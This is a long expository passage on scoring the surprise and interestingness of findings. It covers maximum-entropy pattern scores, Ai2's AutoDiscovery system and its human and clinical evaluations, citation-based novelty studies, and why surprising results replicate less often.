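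The test can also exclude useful results. It takes the sales totals as known, so finding out which products sell best doesn't count as interesting. A new shop manager might care more about that than about any unexpected combination.

### Scoring against what the user believes

A shuffled copy of the data represents a user who knows only the totals. De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, replaced the copies with an explicit model of such a user's beliefs. De Bie chose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that match what the user knows, because any other would add assumptions the user never made. The model also gives exact probabilities for very unlikely patterns. With 1,000 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is too coarse after correcting for a search through millions of patterns.

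De Bie then scores a pattern by how much it tells the user for its length:

interest = −log₂ P(pattern) / description length of the pattern

A pattern's score is its surprisal under the model of the user's beliefs, divided by the number of bits needed to state it. Without the division, the entire database would be the best pattern.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 abstracts, each containing 50 of 5,000 different words. "Data" and "method" each appear in half the abstracts, so the user expects to find them together in about 250. "Support" and "vector" each appear in 1 abstract in 32, so the user expects to find them together in about one. For each abstract in a pattern, a word contributes 1 bit if it appears in half the collection and 5 bits if it appears in 1 abstract in 32. De Bie's code takes about 6.6 bits to name each abstract or word, plus a fixed 87 bits.

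| Pattern | Surprisal | Description length | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data" and "method" in 250 abstracts | 500 bits | 1,758 bits | 0.28 |
| "Support" and "vector" in 20 abstracts | 200 bits | 233 bits | 0.86 |

The common pair has more total surprisal because it covers many abstracts, but the rare pair gives the user three times as much information per bit.

De Bie applied the score to 859 abstracts from a data mining conference. An older method, which favours patterns that cover a large part of the table, ranked "algorithm" and "data" first. De Bie's method ranked the words of "support vector machine" and "classify" first. Most of its top 15 were recognisable research topics, but it also ranked the words of "state of the art" seventh, "take into account" ninth and "play a role" tenth. In abstracts from another conference, "state of the art" came second.

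These phrases are real patterns, and they score high because the model contains word frequencies and document lengths but no English idioms. The model has the same weakness as a program that discovers that pregnant patients are female. A data miner would already know the phrase "support vector machine" too. The list may still be a good summary for a newcomer to the field, but De Bie judged its quality without asking outside readers to rate it.

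In principle, the remedy is to add more of the user's knowledge to the model. *Summarizing Data Succinctly with the Most Informative Itemsets* (Mampaey, Vreeken and Tatti, 2012) does this during the search by adding each pattern the user has learned to a maximum-entropy model, so a second pattern that follows from the first no longer looks informative. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2009) applies the same idea to randomisation, to test whether a new result only reflects an earlier one. Both approaches reduce repetition within a session, but the knowledge a user brings from outside, such as the phrases of their own language, must still be supplied another way.

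### Planted patterns

One way to test a score without relying on anyone's opinion is to hide patterns in the data and check whether the score ranks them highly. De Bie took three collections of abstracts and added to each a block of ten artificial documents that shared ten artificial words. De Bie's score ranked the block first in all three collections, while the older method ranked it 71st, 94th and below 100th.

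Zimmermann, in *Objectively evaluating interestingness measures for frequent itemset mining*, argued for testing on artificial data with planted patterns because expert ratings are suspect, since people tend to see patterns where there are none. Zimmermann generated artificial shopping baskets from 10 or 100 planted combinations of about four items each, using 2,000 possible items. Mining recovered most of the planted combinations but also many unrelated ones, and the interestingness scores removed only some of these. A significance test based on De Bie's model kept quite a few of the unrelated combinations and rejected some of the planted ones.

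The results were much worse when items were missing at random from the planted combinations, as when a shopper doesn't buy butter because there is already some at home. Only a few of the patterns found matched a planted one, and most were fragments. Zimmermann had set lenient thresholds, so stricter ones might have helped, but with real data nobody knows where to set them.

Like laboratory tasks, planted patterns can't show whether a score finds what matters. Zimmermann thought the clearest evidence of usefulness would come from people applying mined patterns in the field the data came from, but knew of no study that had looked for such evidence.

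## Expert ratings of findings an AI system selected for surprise

A language model trained on large amounts of text would assign a high probability to pregnant patients being female, so measuring surprise against the model's probabilities should filter out such obvious rules. Agarwal and colleagues used this idea to build AutoDiscovery, a project of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They chose surprise partly because Shi and Evans had linked it to the impact of published papers. They also had people rate the hypotheses for interest and usefulness as well as surprise, which the data mining studies had not done.

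### From true-or-false answers to a score

AutoDiscovery asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, with some randomness so that the answers can vary. It then analyses the data, shows the model the result and asks again. With GPT-4o, it asked the question 30 times in each round.

AutoDiscovery turns the counts into a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α + β) and narrows as α and β grow. AutoDiscovery starts from Beta(1, 1), under which all probabilities are equally likely. Each "true" adds 1 to α and each "false" adds 1 to β. It adds the replies from the second round to those from the first.

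Suppose there are 10 questions per round, and the model answers "true" 8 times before the analysis and never after it. The prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75, and the posterior is Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41. The Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the second distribution from the first:

surprise = ln [B(9, 3) / B(9, 13)] + 10 × [ψ(13) − ψ(22)] ≈ 8.58 − 5.42 = 3.16 nats

Here B is the beta function and ψ is the digamma function. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the finding scores about 4.6 bits. The calculation does not depend on what the hypothesis is about.

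The score also depends on how many times the model is asked. With 30 questions per round and the same proportions (24 "true" before, none after), the surprise would be 9.9 nats, even though the data and the model haven't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs with the same settings.

In the original version, the search didn't use the size of the surprise. A hypothesis earned a reward of 1 if the mean belief reached or crossed 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This rule can have odd results, again with 10 questions per round:

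| "True" before | "True" after | Mean belief | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.75 → 0.41 | 3.2 nats | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 → 0.55 | 4.7 nats | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.42 → 0.55 | 0.5 nats | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.6 nats | 0 |

In the second row, the model's replies were unanimous before it saw the data, and nearly all of them reversed afterward. This is the largest surprise in the table, but it receives no reward because the mean stays just above 0.5. The third row ends with the same posterior but receives the full reward because the data moved a nearly even belief across 0.5.

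Agarwal and colleagues replaced this rule in February 2026 with a reward proportional to the change in the mean. They also increased the number of possible answers from two to five, ranging from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that only moderately favors "true" will output it too often when it has just two options. Their human ratings come from the original version.

Small choices about how to record beliefs can reverse a result, as *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) found in a pre-registered study. A panel of language models estimated the probability that an effect would be higher under some condition. For hypotheses that the effect would be lower, the researchers at first used 100% minus that figure, which also includes the chance of no difference. If the panel gave 30% to "higher", 30% to "lower" and 40% to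 "no difference", a "lower" hypothesis would get a prior of 70% and could never count as surprising, while an equally improbable "higher" hypothesis could. With these priors, one method of generating hypotheses seemed to produce more that were both true and surprising than simply asking for them did. The advantage reversed when the researchers obtained a separate prior for "lower". AutoDiscovery asks about each hypothesis directly, so it avoids this mistake.

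### Searching 21 data sets

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each hypothesis gets a priority:

priority = surprises per visit in its branch + C × √(2 ln N(parent) / N(hypothesis))

N is the number of times the search has visited a hypothesis or its descendants, and C is a constant. The first term is larger for branches that have produced many surprises, and the second is larger for branches that the search has visited rarely. The search then gives the language model the chain of earlier experiments and results in the chosen branch, and the model proposes another experiment.

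Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 data sets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. Tree search found 5% to 29% more surprises than the other search methods and came first on 17 data sets. When they used the reasoning model o4-mini instead of GPT-4o, a simpler search that always extended the best branch did as well as tree search. Annotators from the team checked 175 experiments from one data set and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully carried out.

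In these comparisons, a finding counts as surprising if it surprised the language model. In most such findings, the model had predicted that the data would support the hypothesis, and they didn't. It can be worth knowing that a plausible idea failed, but a data set too small to reveal a real effect can cause the same drop in belief.

### What surprised people

For the human study, Agarwal and colleagues compared Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards. Each steered the search by the share of "yes" answers the language model gave when asked directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each hypothesis.

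| What steered the search | Raters surprised | Average interest | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is the best evidence so far that a purpose-free measure can agree with human surprise. Asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising worked worst, so it matters a lot whether a system measures a change in the model's beliefs or asks the model to judge surprise.

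The raters were less expert than the paper's term "domain experts" suggests. They came from the recruitment site Prolific and had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific field, though not necessarily the field of the data. The median rater took 20 minutes to read about a data set and judge 20 hypotheses. However, raters who said they were highly familiar with the data were surprised by 62% of the hypotheses found with Bayesian surprise, almost the same share as the other raters.

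Agarwal and colleagues also don't make clear exactly how they pooled the hypotheses. They describe 1,620 hypotheses from four data sets in one place and "500+" in another. These numbers would both fit if 1,620 were the number of ratings, with three ratings for each of 540 hypotheses. They also call the pooled items "LLM surprisal hypotheses", which suggests that they kept only hypotheses that had surprised the language model. For the three simpler rewards, this could mean hypotheses that passed the same belief-shift test or hypotheses that scored well on the reward being used.

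If it means the second, part of the gap results from the method. Raters used a slider to show how strongly they believed each hypothesis, and they apparently counted as surprised when the data contradicted that belief. Bayesian surprise selects hypotheses for which the data contradict the model's belief, whereas the simpler rewards depend only on an opinion of the hypothesis. The 67% would then mainly show that educated people share many of GPT-4o's expectations, which is still useful because it means the model can stand in for a human observer fairly well.

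Bayesian surprise agreed with human surprise 64% of the time among raters with low familiarity, 66% with medium and 62% with high, so the overall figure of 67% can't be an average of the three. Agarwal and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have taken a majority vote among the three raters of each hypothesis, which can raise a rate that is already above one half. But a majority vote should also have lowered the low rates for the other rewards, and their overall figures look like ordinary averages. It is safer to say that Bayesian surprise agreed with human surprise a little under two thirds of the time. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with the other rewards, which had much lower rates.

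### Interest and usefulness

The ratings for interest and usefulness hardly differ between the four rewards, even though the search with one reward surprised people six times as often as the search with another.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness lack a clear meaning, so automated versions of them are unlikely to be good guides. This is plausible, since even searches steered by the model's estimates of interest or usefulness did not raise the matching human rating. Raters who spend a minute on a hypothesis may also be generous, and the average ratings are all well above 0.5, which meant "unsure".

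But the words could have a clear enough meaning, and surprise could fail to select for it. We could test this by checking whether the three people who rated the same hypothesis agreed about how interesting it was. Agreement would suggest that some hypotheses were more interesting than others and that none of the rewards found more of them, while disagreement would favor the authors' explanation. The published table gives the agreement between raters for surprise (0.51 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect) but not for interest or usefulness.

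The wording of the questions suggests another explanation. Raters were asked whether the hypothesis was interesting and whether "knowing the truth value" could be useful, to them or to the scientific community, so they were judging a question without its answer. Someone who thinks it would be useful to know whether education protects against dementia should give the same rating whichever way the data turn out, but Bayesian surprise depends on the result. The study therefore tested whether a search for surprise leads to questions that people consider more worth asking, and it found no sign of this. It didn't test whether surprising results are more interesting than expected ones.

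### Surprises that follow from earlier finds

Amayuelas and colleagues note that AutoDiscovery keeps its results in the search tree and doesn't update its model. The model's prior for the 400th hypothesis comes from the same fixed beliefs as its prior for the first. Suppose the finding that wealthier people in a data set save less counts as surprising. The same finding for the men, the women and the people over 40 may count as surprising again.

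Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. Before asking for the model's prior, they showed it the 25 most similar hypotheses the system had already tested, with their results. They used GPT-5-mini as the observer and counted a surprise when its average belief moved by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five data sets, the number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53, a drop of 37.5%.

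They call these 37.5% spurious, but the figure is a net change. Once the model could take earlier results into account, about 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared because those results had led the model to expect the wrong thing.

They also asked experts in neuroscience and social science to judge about 50 hypotheses each from their own field, and showed them the five most similar earlier results for each hypothesis. The experts changed their beliefs in about half the cases. They considered the earlier results informative for 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that had surprised AutoDiscovery (29.5%) and 8 of the 32 in social science (25%). The paper's introduction describes these hypotheses as "substantially implied" by earlier discoveries, which is a stronger claim, since a result can be informative without settling the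 next question. With samples this small, the true shares could easily be 15% or 40%. The appendix meant to describe the study contains only "TBA", so the number of experts is unknown.

The obvious remedy is to reward the search only for findings that still surprise a model with access to earlier results. This made no difference to the number of such findings. The reward decides which branch to extend, but the system then picked at random from the hypotheses that the language model had already proposed for that branch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed this step in three ways:

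- They dropped a candidate if earlier results had already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
- They preferred candidates that differed most from what the system had already tested.
- They removed duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

In runs of 500 hypotheses, these changes raised the number of surprises found by 30.6%, or about 41. Removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of the gain, since the full method found about 21 more surprises than the original search with duplicates removed. The final system did about equally well with either reward.

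The authors also measured the gain with the same model and the same 25 earlier results that the system used to drop candidates, so some improvement was to be expected. Nobody asked people whether the additional findings surprised them or mattered to them. The authors acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth reconsidering given stronger or conflicting evidence.

### Comparisons with newer systems

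Two later studies compared AutoDiscovery with other systems, and it did poorly in both. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) ran several systems on 40 tasks that came without a research question, using the same newer language model, Qwen3.5-plus, for each system. Another language model scored every claim from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and on how much it added to a basic first analysis. Claims that scored at least 4 on both counted as high quality. On the computational biology tasks, 9.1% of AutoDiscovery's claims were high quality, compared with 13.7% for a plain coding agent told only to analyse the data and report its findings.

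This suggests that steering by surprise can be worse than no special steering. But each system could run code only 40 times per task, while Agarwal and colleagues had designed AutoDiscovery for hundreds of experiments. A tree search needs many results to separate good branches from bad ones. The judge was also a language model, and Chen and colleagues were presenting a competing system.

The other study, *Searching for What Matters* (2026), planted 351 causes in 15 artificial data sets of at least a million rows each. The variables came from real data sets on subjects such as health and finance. One cause might be, for example, that customers are more likely to leave after 47 days without a purchase. The researchers could check any proposed cause by changing the variable in their simulation and watching the outcome.

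The researchers scored each system by F1, which combines the share of its hypotheses that were correct with the share of planted causes it found. AutoDiscovery scored 0.27, the coding agent Claude Code 0.35, and their own system, HypAgent, 0.49. After each discovery, HypAgent removes from the data what that discovery explains, so strong effects no longer hide weaker ones.

The researchers suggest that a reward for surprise favours unexpected associations over causes that are real but unsurprising. This fits how AutoDiscovery works, since it gives no reward for a correct hypothesis that the model already believed. Despite the paper's title, the test counts every planted cause equally, as other tests with planted patterns do.

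### Oncologists and a cancer data set

Doctors who used AutoDiscovery on cancer data could judge results as well as questions. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of clinical and genetic records on thousands of tumours. *Revealing What Was Missed*, by Paulson, Stanton and Reitz, reports that the system reproduced well-established findings that inform current treatment, including that BRAF mutations are more common in younger people with melanoma. The system labelled these findings important but unsurprising. The doctors found this reassuring, and it is the right behaviour in a search for new results, but a list ranked by surprise would put some of the most important facts in the data near the bottom.

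A finding can score high for surprise without overturning an expectation. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports that mutations in two genes, PIK3CA and TP53, occurred together in the same breast tumour less often than chance would predict. The system registered this as a strong surprise because the model's average belief rose to 0.82 from 0.50, a starting value that favoured neither outcome. The oncologists found the result striking.

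Majumder, Linak and colleagues report the most detailed test in *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*. They first let AutoDiscovery generate 100 hypotheses about 1,097 people with breast cancer, without medical guidance. The analysis made 27 of the hypotheses look more likely than before, but none of the 27 was judged clinically useful.

A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing notes of up to 47 words each on the usefulness and limitations of these hypotheses. The system took the notes as input and tested another 500 hypotheses, 108 of which looked more likely after testing. The team focused on the 13 with the largest rise in belief. The first two were notable, but doctors could not yet act on them. The third was that two immune checkpoint genes are more active in invasive lobular carcinoma, a less common type of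 breast cancer, than in the common ductal type. Some immunotherapy trials had excluded lobular tumours, partly because doctors thought these tumours provoked little immune response.

The team confirmed the difference in a second group of patients, with 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours, but it was small. Median activity was 5.54 compared with 5.48 for one gene, and 5.51 compared with 5.45 for the other. In the laboratory, 12 lobular tumours contained more of the relevant immune cells than healthy breast tissue did. This supports the idea that the tumours provoke an immune response, but it doesn't test the comparison with ductal tumours. Earlier studies of the same atlas had also pointed to stronger immune responses in lobular cancer. According to GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*, the team cautioned that the finding doesn't prove immunotherapy would work.

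Surprise was clearly of some use here, because it reduced 500 hypotheses to a list short enough for a specialist to read, and a valuable one ranked third. The notes may have been essential too, and the study's abstract gives them much of the credit. But the second run was five times as long as the first, so a longer run without notes might have found the same thing. The share of hypotheses that ended up looking more likely was no higher with the notes (22%) than without (27%).

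Ai2 (2026) leaves out the unguided run in its newsletter account of the discovery, though it says that scientists must decide what is meaningful and worth pursuing. In the second run, a specialist had begun to do this before the search started. The formula for surprise was still purpose-free, but the specialist had given the system notes on what a doctor would find useful.

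## Surprise, citation and replication in published science

The designers of AutoDiscovery chose surprise partly because it seemed to predict the impact of published papers. The evidence came from *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023), in which Shi and Evans scored millions of papers by how improbable each looked given earlier papers, then compared those scores with citation counts. The study was observational, so a link between surprise and citation need not be causal, but its sample is far larger than any set of expert ratings.

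### Scoring a paper against its predecessors

Shi and Evans used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They described each paper in two ways. Its content was its set of subject keywords, and its context was the set of journals in its reference list. For each year, they fitted a model to everything published up to that point. The model gives each keyword a probability of belonging to each of several hidden dimensions, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. A paper's novelty is then a surprisal:

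novelty = −log Σ_d Π_i θ_id

where θ_id is the probability that keyword i belongs to dimension d. Suppose there are only two dimensions, cardiology and soil science, and a paper has three keywords. If each keyword has a probability of 0.9 of belonging to cardiology, the sum is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, and the novelty is 0.45 bits. If one of them is instead a soil science keyword, the sum falls to 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.09, and the novelty rises to 3.5 bits. The score for journals works the same way.

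To test the model, they gave it a real combination from the following year and a random one of the same size. It rated the real one as more likely 98% of the time for biomedical keywords and 99% of the time for the journals that biomedical papers cited. (For this test, the model also took the popularity of each keyword or journal into account.)

They then looked at about 10 million biomedical papers published up to 2000, which had had time to collect citations. A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. Papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising journals were four times as likely. Papers that were highest on both were about five times as likely. According to the *Peer Review File* (2023), nearly half of this last group were hits.

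A surprising mix of cited journals predicted a paper's citations better than surprising keywords did. Papers that won a Nobel prize, however, had surprising keywords but cited a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans suggest that this is because any scientist can cite a paper, whereas a prize usually comes from a single discipline. Which kind of surprise is more closely linked to importance therefore depends on whether citations or prizes are used to measure it.

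### Familiar material with a few odd pairs

An earlier and better-known result gives surprise a smaller role. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million papers from all fields. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list. They then shuffled the citations while keeping the number each paper made and received, much like the swap test that data miners use on tables. A pair is conventional if it occurs more often in the real data than in the shuffled data, and unusual if less often.

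They classified each paper by its typical pair and by whether about a tenth or more of its pairs were unusual. The table gives the share of 1990s papers that were among the 5% most cited within eight years.

| Typical pair | Some unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than in most papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

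The group with the highest hit rate, about 9%, draws mainly on very familiar combinations and adds a few unusual ones. Papers with unusual pairs but a less conventional base were hits hardly more often than the 5% average. A search that only maximised improbability might therefore miss the best group, although Shi and Evans found that the chance of a hit kept rising with their own score. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Uzzi and colleagues scored pairs of journals and Shi and Evans scored whole combinations.

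The pattern has held up, though it is getting weaker. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) repeated the analysis on nearly 38 million papers from a different database. The same group had the highest hit rate in every decade that could be tested, but that rate fell from 9.08% for papers from the 1960s to 7.37% for papers from the 2000s. For the 1990s it was 7.85%, compared with 9.11% in the original analysis. Among 3,190 articles in three leading sociology journals, however, neither surprising content nor surprising context significantly predicted citations.

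The type of novelty in a paper may matter more for citations than the amount. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) compared papers with new theory, new methods, new results or some mixture of these. Over five years, papers that were new only in their results received roughly 19% more citations than papers that were new in all three, while those with new theory and methods but no new results received about 17% fewer.

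Expert opinion can be used to check a novelty measure without relying on citations. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) compared papers' calculated novelty with tags assigned by experts. In one version of the measure, papers tagged "interesting hypothesis" had an average score of 0.163, compared with 0.143 for papers without the tag. Papers tagged "new finding" averaged 0.145, compared with 0.142 for those without that tag, a difference that chance could explain. The score therefore agrees slightly with experts' views on which hypotheses are interesting, but hardly at all with their views on which findings are new.

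### The papers nobody published

Shi and Evans could only score papers that had passed peer review. One of their referees worried about this, because surprising combinations are easy to produce and "many of them are crackpot ideas". The few that pass review have already convinced sceptical readers, so they should do well.

This could explain much of the effect. Suppose journals accept half of conventional manuscripts and a tenth of surprising ones, and that 10% of the published conventional papers and 50% of the published surprising ones become hits. From 1,000 manuscripts of each kind, journals would publish 500 conventional papers and 100 surprising ones, and each group would produce 50 hits. Surprise would then strongly predict hits among published papers but would not help an editor choosing among submissions. Shi and Evans accept this limitation and expect that the link depends on the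 scepticism new work meets in peer review.

The score does not filter out nonsense. The model could tell real papers from random sets of keywords because the random sets were usually less probable, so a ranking by improbability should put most of the random sets above the real papers. Referees had removed noise before the analysis began, but a machine that generates its own hypotheses has no such filter unless someone adds one.

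### What a citation count includes

Citations reflect importance to some extent. Shi and Evans mention a 1997 paper on a program for searching protein and DNA databases. The paper became one of the 15 most cited ever because so many biologists used the program. The combination of journals it cited was in the 97th percentile for surprise, but its combination of keywords was only in the 15th.

Citation counts also depend on factors that have little to do with importance. Papers in large fields have more potential citers, and Shi and Evans compared each paper with all others from the same year, regardless of field. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports a similar criticism, that journal pairs ignore differences between fields and between journals, though Uzzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they controlled for field. In *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*,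 papers by larger and more reputable teams received more citations. Free papers also have more potential citers than paywalled ones.

Citation counts can understate a paper's value. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), which uses the same kind of surprise score, notes that early papers in a popular direction may receive few citations even as their combinations become routine. Ke and colleagues cite earlier work in which novel papers were less likely to be highly cited in the first few years but more likely to be in the long run. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* uses expected citations to predict impact but warns that they do not fully capture relevance for technology, policy or clinical practice.

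The surprise score is a limited test of purpose-free measures because it is neither information gain nor compression progress. It depends on a paper's keywords and references, so a trial showing that a drug works can get the same score as one showing that it doesn't. Information gain would depend on the result. Compression progress is high when data become shorter to describe, whereas the surprise score is high for improbable combinations, which take more bits to describe.

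*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) calculates each paper's surprise twice, once with a model from the year of publication and once with a model from two years later. If a combination had a surprisal of 12 bits at first and 7 bits later, the newer model saves 5 bits on the same paper. This is the comparison Schmidhuber asked for, between old and new compressors on the same data, except that it leaves out the length of the model. But a fad would produce the same saving as easily as a discovery, since the 5 bits may only mean that other scientists copied the combination.

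### Surprising effects that failed to replicate

A paper can collect many citations and still be wrong. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did.

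The project also had ratings of how surprising each original effect was. The rank correlation between surprise and successful replication was −0.244, so more surprising effects replicated less often. This is roughly the correlation expected if 46% of the less surprising half and 26% of the more surprising half had replicated. With only 97 studies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.42. An index of the original result's importance, based partly on citations, had a correlation of −0.105 with replication, too small to distinguish from zero.

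Part of the link between surprise and failed replication may come from differences between fields. In social psychology, 25% of the effects replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology. If social psychologists also reported more surprising effects, the correlation would appear even if surprise made no difference within either field.

Low replication rates also appear outside psychology and in studies published after 2008, the year the project drew on. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The paper lists a research culture that rewards novel and "interesting" findings among the factors that worsen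 the usual causes of low replicability.

### Why improbable hypotheses produce false discoveries

Surprising findings should fail more often even if every scientist is honest and careful. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, their experiments detect 80 of the true ones. With a false-positive rate of 5%, they also give positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are true. If the hypotheses are more surprising and only 10 of the 1,000 are true, the same experiments produce 8 true positives and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of the positive results are true.

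In general, if a share q of the hypotheses is true,

share of positive results that are true = 0.8q / [0.8q + 0.05(1 − q)]

Someone who updates correctly uses this figure as their new degree of belief. The table compares the resulting information gain with the gain for a system that treats every reported result as certain.

| Hypotheses that are true | Positive results that are true | Gain with correct updating | Gain if the result is taken as settled |
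|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 0.68 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 1.24 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 0.35 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.04 bits | 10.0 bits |

In the last column, the score keeps rising as the hypothesis becomes less plausible. With correct updating, the score rises at first and then falls almost to zero, because a single experiment can't make a very improbable claim believable. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05 = 16, which is 4 bits of evidence, but a hypothesis with a one-in-a-hundred chance needs about 6.6 bits to reach even odds. Similarly, a pattern found by a long search has to make up for the length of that search before it shortens a description.

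Treating positive results as settled is most harmful when a system ranks its findings by surprise. Suppose it tests 500 hypotheses that each have an even chance of being true and 500 that each have one chance in a hundred. It should get about 212 positive results from the first group, of which 200 are true, and 29 from the second, of which 4 are true. The system would put those 29 at the top of its list, and 25 of the findings would be false for a scientist who read only those. AutoDiscovery queries its language model about the hypothesis again after showing it the result, which avoids the mistake only if the model's revised probability allows enough for false positives.

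The model would also need information about how the result was produced. The blog Replication Index recounts that Simmons and colleagues showed in 2011 how questionable but common statistical practices could raise the false-positive rate from 5% to more than 50% in some scenarios. With a false-positive rate of 50%, a positive result for a hypothesis with a one-in-ten chance of being true would be correct only 15% of the time. The replication rate alone therefore can't show whether psychologists tested too many unlikely hypotheses or tested reasonable ones badly.

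Correct updating also changes which experiment looks interesting next. If someone repeats the test of a one-in-a-hundred hypothesis, with the same power and false-positive rate, and gets another positive result, the probability that the hypothesis is true rises from 14% to 72%. This is an information gain of 1.26 bits, more than three times the gain from the original discovery. A system that treated the first result as certain would assign the replication a score of zero and have no reason to run it.
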